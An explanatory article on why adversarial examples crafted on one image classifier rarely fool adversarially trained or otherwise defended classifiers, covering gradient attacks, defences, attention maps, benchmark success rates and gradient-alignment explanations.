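# Why adversarial examples transfer poorly to defended image classifiers

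## What are transfer attacks, defended classifiers and attention maps?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a label such as "cinema" or "tabby cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an alteration computed on one network also causes errors in other networks, even ones with a different design or different training data. They transfer much less often to defended classifiers, whose builders have prepared for such attacks, and there are several competing explanations for this.

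In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a cinema with a tower in three ways, each intended to make Inception v3 label it "missile". Inception v3 is a widely used network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset. The fast gradient sign method changes pixel values by a small fixed amount. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen label. Xiao and colleagues' own method moves pixels slightly sideways without changing their values. Inception v3 labelled all three altered pictures "missile". A second Inception v3, whose training had included adversarial examples, labelled the first two "cinema" but the one with shifted pixels "missile".

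They also drew heat maps of the image areas that contributed to each label. On the ordinary network, the map for the untouched photograph covered both the tower and the building, while the maps for the three "missile" pictures covered only the tower. On the adversarially trained network, the map covered the building again for the two attacks that failed and stayed on the tower for the one that worked.

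The label and the heat map changed together for the cinema photograph, but one example can't show whether the change in the map explains the change in the label. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar explanation, that defended classifiers base their predictions on different regions of the image than undefended ones do, and that this largely accounts for their resistance to transferred attacks. There are other possible explanations. The defended network might be harder to push across a decision boundary from any direction, its gradients might point elsewhere, or it might use different features in the same regions, and the maps might change as a by-product.

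### The perturbation and its budget

Write $x$ for the original image, as a long list of pixel values, $y$ for its correct label and $x^{adv}$ for the altered image. The difference $\delta = x^{adv} - x$ is the perturbation. Attackers usually work under a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The subscript $\infty$ marks the max norm, which is the size of the largest entry, regardless of how many entries change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by up to 16 steps. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 16/255, or about 0.063.

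One reason to limit the change to each value comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An ordinary image file stores 8 bits per value and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. That argument only covers a budget of up to 1. Dong and colleagues use a budget of 16 in their experiments, which rests on the looser expectation that people will still easily recognise the picture. The budget is also a rough measure of what people notice. Xiao and colleagues observe that people don't notice when a whole image moves by one pixel, even though many of its values change a great deal. Their pixel-shifting attack therefore has no such budget, which makes it hard to compare with the others.

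### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The attacks below all use the gradient of the loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a high probability, and large when it does not. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$ contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

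The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each positive entry of the gradient with $+1$ and each negative entry with $-1$. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

The attack can discard the size of each gradient entry and keep only its sign because the max norm limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another. Suppose the loss were exactly linear near $x$, with gradient $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ would then change the loss by $w^\top \delta$, and the largest increase within the budget would come from $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the image has $n$ values and the entries of $w$ have average absolute value $m$, that increase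 equals $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of values even though the budget $\epsilon$ stays the same. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a very small effect per value can add up to a wrong label.

Real networks are not linear over the whole budget, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide as the image moves away from it. The iterative version takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes it like this:

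$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_x^{\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x_t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel value is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the $\mathrm{Clip}$ operation moves it back to that limit. An attacker who sets $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ can leave out the clipping, since $T$ steps of that size cannot change a pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Dong and colleagues (2019) used a budget of 16 and ten steps, which gives a step size of 1.6.

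(The names are a mess. The iterative version appears as I-FGSM in some papers and as the basic iterative method in others. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as starting from a random point near the image, while Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, use the name for a version that starts from the image itself.)

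Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total $g_t$ starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total survives each step. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives back the plain iterative attack, and $\mu = 1$, a common choice, keeps every past gradient at full weight. Gradients differ a lot in size from one step to the next, so the denominator, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps one large gradient from outweighing the rest. The plain iterative attack follows each new gradient greedily and can end in a perturbation that suits the peculiarities of a single network. The running total is meant to make this less likely because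 it changes direction less easily.

Later attacks keep this loop but change the gradient it uses. The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, and the translation-invariant attack, from the 2019 paper, blurs the gradient before taking its sign.

These formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. The attacks on the cinema photograph were targeted, because Xiao and colleagues wanted the label "missile". In a targeted gradient attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the target label and subtracts the gradient step to lower the loss for that label.

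### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

The gradient in the formulas can come from the target, which is the network the attacker wants to fool, or from another network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and computes the gradient on the target directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient on another network, called the surrogate, and then gives the finished image to the target. In the cinema case, the surrogate was the ordinary Inception v3 and the target was its adversarially trained counterpart.

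Awad and colleagues set three conditions for a transfer attack: the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation. The last condition separates transfer attacks from query attacks, in which the attacker submits images to the target and adjusts the perturbation based on the target's outputs. Many papers call both "black-box", so a black-box success rate is not always a transfer result.

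An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, on the theory that a perturbation which fools four networks has a better chance with a fifth. The 2017 momentum paper by Dong and colleagues does this by averaging the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

Here $l_k(x)$ are the logits of the $k$-th surrogate, and the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The attacker computes one loss from the averaged logits and takes its gradient.

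The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Studies differ on whether to count images that the target already misclassified before the attack. In their 2019 paper, Dong and colleagues define the rate as the target's misclassification rate on the adversarial images, which includes them. If a classifier errs on 5% of a set of clean photographs, a perturbation that does nothing will score about 5% on that set. This matters little for a success rate of 80%, but a good deal for the single-digit rates that occur with defended targets. Awad and colleagues instead report the target's accuracy on adversarial images, so a low number means a strong attack.

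### Kinds of defended classifier

A standard model is a classifier trained on ordinary images with no defence. A defended classifier has undergone adversarial training, transforms its input before classifying it, or both.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst image within the budget:

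$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, now written explicitly in the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer attacks the current network, updates the parameters on the resulting images, and then attacks the updated network. Some versions also train on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on fast-gradient-sign images equally.

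The robustness of an adversarially trained network depends heavily on how well the trainer approximates that inner maximum, so networks with this label vary widely in strength. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training against a single-step attack can settle into a degenerate solution. The loss surface becomes sharply curved close to the training images, so a single gradient step no longer finds the perturbations that would fool the network. The training loss is then low even though those perturbations still exist. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point to such perturbations.

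To address this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the perturbations on other, fixed, pre-trained networks and adds those images to the training data. Changes to the new network's parameters don't affect these perturbations, so training cannot lower the loss by making them weak. The method relies on transfer, because a perturbation from another network is a useful stand-in for the inner maximum only because perturbations tend to carry over. These networks therefore train on much the same kind of attack that transfer studies later use against them. The theoretical guarantee covers only future attacks that are not "much stronger", on average, than the ones in training. Both papers by Dong and colleagues use ensemble adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 as targets.

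Input-transforming defences change the image before the classifier receives it. If $t$ is the transformation and $f$ the classifier, the prediction is $f(t(x))$. The transformation can be as plain as JPEG compression, or resizing the image to a random size and padding the edges. It can also be a second neural network. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoising network to stand in front of an unchanged Inception v3. Their first attempt trained the denoiser to restore the original pixel values, but the small errors that remained grew larger from layer to layer inside the classifier. So they changed the training objective to

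$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image, $x$ is the clean one and $f_l$ stands for the classifier's activations at a layer $l$ near its output. With this objective the denoiser is free to leave errors in the pixels as long as the classifier's late activations come out close to those for the clean image.

Defences often combine transformations with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues report that most of the top entries in the final round of a 2017 defence competition, including the random-resizing defence, built on the ensemble adversarially trained model they had released. A low attack success rate against such an entry does not show whether the transformation or the adversarial training was responsible.

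### Attention maps

An attention map is a heat map of the image areas that influence a prediction. The area it marks as most important for the predicted class is the discriminative region, whose border depends on the cutoff chosen for the heat map. For example, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum to draw boxes around objects.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the method behind the cinema maps. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids whose cells still correspond to places in the image. In some architectures the network averages each grid into a single number and computes the score for class $c$ as a weighted sum of those averages. One can swap the order of the two sums:

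$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k, \qquad L^c_{\mathrm{CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that the network learned for feature map $k$ and class $c$. The map $L^c_{\mathrm{CAM}}$ gives each cell's contribution to the score. It is defined only for networks that end this way.

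Grad-CAM removes the restriction. In place of learned weights it uses the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each feature map, averaged over the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c_{\mathrm{Grad\text{-}CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative values to zero, so only cells that count in favour of the class remain.

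Both formulas contain the class $c$, and the weights for "missile" differ from those for "cinema", so the two maps can differ even for the same network and image. If Xiao and colleagues drew each map for the label that the network gave, as is usual, then some of the movement from building to tower in the cinema photograph may come only from the change of label.

CAM and Grad-CAM map location only coarsely. For VGG, a common older network, the Grad-CAM grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to cover the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues note that in one example the map easily locates the cat but does not show why the network predicted "tiger cat".

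The plain input gradient works at the level of pixels. It is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value $x_i$:

$$G_i^c = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}$$

Some authors instead take the derivative of the loss, so the map shows the gradient whose sign the attacker uses in the fast gradient sign method. Gradient maps have fine detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they barely distinguish between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two labels look nearly the same.

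Integrated gradients add up such derivatives along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $b$, usually black, and ends at the real image. Awad and colleagues give the sum that people compute in practice:

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i) \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $s$ is the number of steps (they used 20), and $f$ is the model output under study. Because of the factor $x_i - b_i$, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black, whatever its influence on the prediction.

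The input gradient and integrated gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel's value, either at the image itself or along the path from the baseline to the image. A CAM map shows where the evidence for a class is located, so it can differ from a gradient map of the same network without either being wrong.

All four maps are calculations that a researcher performs on a network from outside, and they work even on convolutional networks, which have no attention mechanism. They are unrelated to the attention weights inside a transformer, which the transformer computes while it processes an image and which set how much each patch draws on the others. The shared name makes the two easy to confuse, especially in studies such as that of Awad and colleagues, who compute integrated gradients and include vision transformers among their models.

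## How much less often do attacks succeed on defended classifiers?

Published success rates against defended classifiers range from under 1% of images to over 60%, depending on the defence, the budget and what counts as a success. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) has the cleanest comparison because its two targets differed mainly in their training. Both were ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially. The attacks used 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and a budget of 4, a quarter of the budget in Dong and colleagues' experiments. An attack counted as a success if it changed the label that the target gave.

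Nine of the thirteen attacks are transfer attacks that use a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. Three are the familiar momentum, diverse-inputs and translation-invariance attacks. Two "variance-tuning" attacks also use gradients from images close to the current one. Admix blends a little of other photographs into the image before computing the gradient. Ghost networks randomly perturb the surrogate's skip connections so that one network can stand in for many. LGV trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate, collects 40 sets of weights during that training, and attacks those. The universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

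Eight of the nine attacks changed between 44% and 90% of the labels on the standard ResNet-50, but all nine changed less than 3% on the adversarially trained one. The ninth attack, the universal perturbation, changed only 8.9% on the standard model and about 1% on the adversarially trained one.

(The paper's introduction advertises a fall from 87.39% to 2.17% for LGV. Those two figures come from different architectures, a standard ResNet-50 and a defended ResNet-18. The matched pair gives much the same answer, so nothing turns on it.)

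### Nine models from a public leaderboard

Djilani and colleagues took nine ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong white-box attack. Three of the models are residual networks from 2020 with plain adversarial training. One is a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers. Four are large networks, two convolutional and two transformers, that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained adversarially with heavy data augmentation for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The last is an ensemble that blends a defended network with a standard one.

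The table gives success rates in percent at a budget of 4. All columns except AutoAttack are pure transfer attacks from a standard surrogate.

| Target | AutoAttack (white-box) | Momentum | Diverse inputs | Translation-invariant | Admix | Universal | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | – | 57.8 | 71.3 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 8.9 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-18, defended | 50.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
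| ResNet-50, defended | 43.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2, defended | 42.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem, defended | 34.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, defended | 28.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Swin-B, defended | 27.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
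| Swin-L, defended | 26.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L ensemble | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The variance-tuning attacks, Ghost networks and a tenth transfer attack, which gives more weight to gradients from skip connections, all have success rates within half a percentage point of the momentum attack's on every defended model. The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. Admix's success rate on the standard ResNet-50 is 77.90% in one table and 99.95% in another, and LGV's on the defended ResNet-50 is either 2.92% or 1.33%. With either set of numbers, attacks succeed far less often on defended models than on standard ones.

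The AutoAttack column shows that perturbations within the budget can change a quarter to a half of these models' predictions. On the defended ResNet-50, AutoAttack finds such perturbations for 26 times as many images as the momentum attack does. So the target's robustness can explain only part of the poor transfer, because a standard surrogate's gradients don't lead to most of the perturbations that would work.

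Networks that resist AutoAttack better generally resist transfer attacks better too. Liu and colleagues' four networks resist both better than the three residual networks do. But the link is loose within a family. AutoAttack's success rate is almost eight points lower on WideResNet-50-2 than on ResNet-18, while most of the transfer rates are slightly higher.

The ensemble has the lowest AutoAttack rate in the table, yet transfer attacks fool it about as often as they fool the plain residual networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network inside the ensemble is the cause. The surrogate is also a standard model, so perturbations that work on it may also work on that half of the ensemble. They did not test this by swapping the component out. If they are right, similarity between surrogate and target affects transfer separately from how robust the target is.

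All these rates are for standard surrogates; a defended surrogate raises the rates on defended targets by about six percentage points on average.

### Larger budgets and longer attacks

Attacks succeed more often on both kinds of model when the budget is larger. Each cell gives the success rate in percent at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, with ten steps per attack.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
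|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8 / 77.3 / 88.8 | 1.7 / 3.6 / 11.2 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 3.4 |
| Diverse inputs | 71.3 / 87.1 / 94.6 | 2.2 / 4.4 / 13.1 | 0.9 / 1.8 / 4.5 |
| Translation-invariant | 43.6 / 66.4 / 83.5 | 2.8 / 5.6 / 18.0 | 1.1 / 2.4 / 6.8 |
| Admix | 77.9 / 93.0 / 98.3 | 2.7 / 5.2 / 14.5 | 0.9 / 2.0 / 5.1 |
| Universal | 8.9 / 25.7 / 70.8 | 1.0 / 2.6 / 9.7 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 2.5 |
| LGV | 90.1 / 98.1 / 99.7 | 2.9 / 5.6 / 15.5 | 1.0 / 1.9 / 4.8 |

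Djilani and colleagues write that the gap narrows at a budget of 16, which holds for the ratio of success rates but mostly not for the difference between them. The momentum attack fools the standard ResNet-50 about 34 times as often as the defended one at a budget of 4, and about 8 times as often at 16. But the difference grows from 56 to 78 percentage points. It also grows for every other attack in the table except LGV, which had already changed 90% of the standard model's labels at the smallest budget.

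The attacks also rank differently on defended models. The translation-invariant attack is the second weakest of the six on the standard model but the strongest on both defended models at a budget of 16. An attack's success against standard models is therefore a poor predictor of its success against defended ones.

Running the attacks for more steps barely improves their success rates. At a perturbation budget of 16, going from 10 to 50 steps raises the momentum attack's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 11.2% to 13.3%, and the translation-invariant attack's from 18.0% to 20.3%. On Swin-L, the success rate of one variance-tuning attack falls from 5.1% to 4.6%. We would expect this if the extra steps mostly fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. The results also make it hard to attribute the gap to attacks stopping too early.

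### Attacks that query the target

The other four of the thirteen attacks are query attacks. BASES starts from ten standard surrogates and uses the target's responses to adjust each one's weight. TREMBA learns a compact space of perturbations from four standard surrogates and searches it with queries. SignFlip and Square use no surrogates and are limited to 1,000 queries per image. SignFlip uses only the target's label, while Square tries random square-shaped changes and uses the target's confidence scores.

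At a budget of 4, BASES changes 81% of the standard ResNet-50's predictions and 2.8% of the defended one's. For TREMBA, the figures are 90% and 3.6%. On the defended model, the two attacks that rely on standard surrogates do hardly better than pure transfer, even though they also use the target's outputs. With four times the computation, BASES changes 2.6% of the defended model's predictions and TREMBA changes 5.2%. SignFlip changes 4.3%.

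Square succeeds 16% of the time, more than five times as often as the best transfer attack, and its success rate is still 8.7% on Swin-L. It uses no gradients from the target or any other model. A mostly random search guided by the target's scores therefore finds far more working perturbations than the gradients of a standard network do.

TREMBA improves most with a larger budget. With a budget of 16, its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 is 33%, rising to 38% with twice the queries. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which seems right for BASES (13.8% to 14.1%) but slightly overstated for TREMBA.

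### Two ways to mismeasure the gap

Some of the much higher success rates in the literature include images that the model misclassified even without an attack. Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, a standard model misclassifies 50 with no attack and an adversarially trained model misclassifies 350. A transfer attack then fools the standard model on 760 of the 950 images it had classified correctly, and the defended model on 13 of its 650. The attack's success rate on the defended model is 2%, but counting the 350 earlier errors as successes would raise it to 36%.

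| | Standard model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 50 | 350 |
| Newly wrong after it | 760 | 13 |
| Success among images first classified correctly | 80% | 2% |
| All wrong labels, as a share of 1,000 | 81% | 36.3% |

The attack is 40 times as successful against the standard model as against the defended one on the first measure, but only slightly more than twice as successful on the second, because nearly all the defended model's counted failures are mistakes it would have made without the attack. Counting these mistakes tends to understate the defense's effect, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The figure of 350 such mistakes is realistic, as Liu and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 63% to 67% for three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

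A white-box attack's success rate depends on whether it counts all errors or only changed predictions. RobustBench lists the defended ResNet-50 from *RobustBlack* at 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the network misclassifies 65% of images. Djilani and colleagues report that AutoAttack changes 43.8% of the network's predictions. Both numbers are correct, but the second leaves out errors that the attack left unchanged. This definition also allows success rates below 1% on networks that misclassify a fifth or more of clean photographs.

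A perturbation budget well beyond the one the target trained for can also hide the gap. Suppose two networks both score the correct class of an image 10 points above the runner-up. A perturbation from a surrogate reduces this lead by 5 points per unit of budget on the standard network and 1 point per unit on the defended one. At a budget of 4, the standard network gets the image wrong, while the defended network's lead is still 6 points. At 16, both get it wrong. Testing only at 16 would show no difference on this image, although the defended network is one-fifth as sensitive to the perturbation.

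Liu and colleagues trained their networks at a budget of 4, so an attack at 16 has four times the budget used in training. In their white-box tests, the attack budget changed which of two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks was more robust. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 4, a network from earlier work, trained at 16, classified 41.0% of images correctly, while their own network, trained at 4, classified 46.7% correctly. At a budget of 8, the network trained at 16 did better. They also attribute a disagreement between two earlier studies, over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, to the different budgets used in those studies.

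Testing at a budget of 16 is still legitimate, since attackers have no reason to stay within the budget that a defender trained for. But a success rate at 16 on a network trained for 4 partly measures how the defence fails outside its training range, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate at 4.

### Earlier benchmarks and older defences

Results from two large 2023 benchmarks were consistent with this, but less detailed. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models and concluded that adversarial training greatly improves resistance to transfer attacks, and that models with higher white-box robustness also resist transfer better. However, they tested transfer to defended networks only from surrogates that were also adversarially trained, so their results do not show how much less often attacks built on a standard surrogate succeed against defended targets. Among standard models, they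 found less transfer between convolutional networks and transformers than within either group.

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 59 attacks, 30 of them transfer attacks, in nearly 15,000 evaluations. On ImageNet, the transfer attacks are tested on 14 standard models and 3 adversarially trained ones, and the main score averages over all 17. An attack could therefore score 82% by always fooling the standard models and never fooling a defended one. The average hides how well attacks do against defended models, and the ranking mostly reflects performance against standard ones.

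Zheng and colleagues report that perturbations transfer better between models with the same kind of training, which they attribute to the models attending to the same frequencies. They also drew attention maps during attacks and found that successful attacks shift the map from discriminative areas to trivial ones. This finding doesn't show whether defended classifiers attend to different areas than undefended ones before an attack.

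Papers that propose new attacks still report much higher success on defended models. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) average the surrogate's gradient over 20 randomly transformed copies of the image at each step. Their strongest version tilts about half of the copies, as if the camera had moved, and resizes the others. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, this version succeeds on 65% and 60% of images against two ensemble adversarially trained Inception v3 models, 39% against the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, and 76% against Liao and colleagues' denoiser.

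The budget explains only part of the difference from *RobustBlack*, where no pure transfer attack from a standard surrogate succeeds much more than 20% of the time on an adversarially trained network, even at a budget of 16. Liang and colleagues also use a newer and probably stronger attack, and they count every wrong label as a success, so their rates include any errors the targets make on clean images.

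The defences themselves seem to matter most. The guarantee for ensemble adversarial training does not cover attacks as strong as this one, which takes ten steps and uses 20 transformed copies at each. The classifier behind the denoiser is a standard model with no defence of its own against perturbations that survive denoising. The same attack succeeds on 64.5% of images against an undefended vision transformer. By this measure, one of the ensemble adversarially trained Inception networks protects no better than switching to a different architecture would.

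Liang and colleagues ran five attacks of different strengths from the ResNet-50 surrogate, with everything else fixed. On one of the ensemble adversarially trained Inception networks, the success rate rose from 46% for the weakest attack to 65% for the strongest. On a target with ordinary adversarial training, all five attacks had success rates between 40.9% and 43.5%. When a stronger attack barely raises the success rate, most of the counted successes are probably mistakes the network makes with no attack at all, as in the example of the 350 photographs.

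Researchers keep using the 2017 and 2018 defences partly because earlier papers used them, which makes attacks comparable across years. As a result, explanations of transfer have rarely been tested against a strong defence. Djilani and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer. Five had no defended target, three used networks trained on fast-gradient-sign images, and only two used networks trained against PGD.

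## Why does a gradient from one network do little damage to another?

To a first approximation, the damage that a transferred perturbation does depends on how well the signs of the two networks' gradients agree and on how large the target's gradient is. Write $g_s$ for the surrogate's gradient at an image $x$, $g_t$ for the target's gradient at the same image and $J_t$ for the target's loss. While the loss stays close to linear near $x$, a fast-gradient-sign step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss by about $\epsilon \, g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. The white-box maximum is $\epsilon \|g_t\|_1$, where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Calling the ratio of these two increases $\rho$ gives

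$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_1 \, \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

Each pixel value adds the size of the target's gradient entry to the total if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts it if the signs differ. If the signs agree on pixel values that make up a share $a$ of the target's total gradient size, then $\rho = 2a - 1$, so the transferred step is useless when $a = 1/2$.

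If an image has four pixel values and the surrogate's gradient is $(4, -3, 1, -2)$, the attacker's step has the signs $(+, -, +, -)$.

| | Standard target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Target's gradient | (3, −2, −1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.2) |
| Loss increase from the transferred step, per unit of budget | 5 | 1.2 |
| White-box maximum, per unit of budget | 7 | 2.2 |
| Ratio $\rho$ | 0.71 | 0.55 |

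The step does about 4.2 times as much damage to the standard target as to the defended one. This is the product of two ratios: the standard target's gradient is 3.2 times as large, and the step captures a share of it that is 1.3 times as large. Most of the difference in this example therefore comes from the size of the gradient.

How much size and direction each contribute also depends on how the attacker limits the perturbation. If the limit applies to its Euclidean length instead of to each pixel value, the best step follows $g_s$ itself, and the target's loss rises by $\epsilon \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. This cosine is the gradient alignment that most studies report. With the same vectors, it is 0.90 for the standard target and 0.28 for the defended one. The step does ten times as much damage to the standard target, and size and direction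 contribute about equally to that difference.

Gradient alignment is an exact measure for length-limited attacks but only a rough guide for the sign attacks that dominate this literature. The gradients $(1, 3)$ and $(3, -1)$ have a cosine of zero, yet a sign step computed from the first achieves half the largest possible first-order loss increase on the second (2 of 4). The two measures probably agree more closely on real images, where they average over many thousands of values.

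### Experiments on size and direction

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the cosine form and added a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They define it as the variance of that loss at an image when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples from the same source:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[J_s(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[J_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

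Here $J_s$ is the surrogate's loss and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set. If the variance is high, the attack may be climbing a peak in the loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular training set, and a target trained on different data may not have that peak.

The experiments used handwritten eights and nines from the MNIST dataset and Android apps, where the attacker adds features to malware so that it passes as legitimate. For the digits, the target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker altered 1,000 others. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Each type had a strongly regularised version, which training had pushed towards a smooth function, and a weakly regularised one.

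Within each type of digit classifier, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. As a surrogate, it had a less variable loss, and its perturbations transferred better on average. Gradient alignment between surrogate and target correlated with how closely the transferred perturbation resembled the white-box one, and with the ratio of the target's error rate under transfer attack to its error rate under white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the malware experiments confirmed the main findings.

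Gradient size could be compared only between classifiers of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic classifier, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. None of the targets was an adversarially trained network, so applying the three factors to defended image classifiers is an extrapolation.

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, changed gradient alignment directly by training pairs of networks with an extra loss term that pushed their input gradients towards being perpendicular or opposite. Transfer within the pairs fell significantly. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the networks in a pair otherwise had the same task and design. The paper also uses gradient size to explain why perturbations often pass more easily from network A to network B than from B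 to A. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry, but a difference in gradient size can.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports correlations of 0.990 to 0.997 between gradient alignment and transfer. These come from rearrangements of a single defence, though, and the rank correlations are as low as 0.829. I would not expect correlations this high across unrelated networks.

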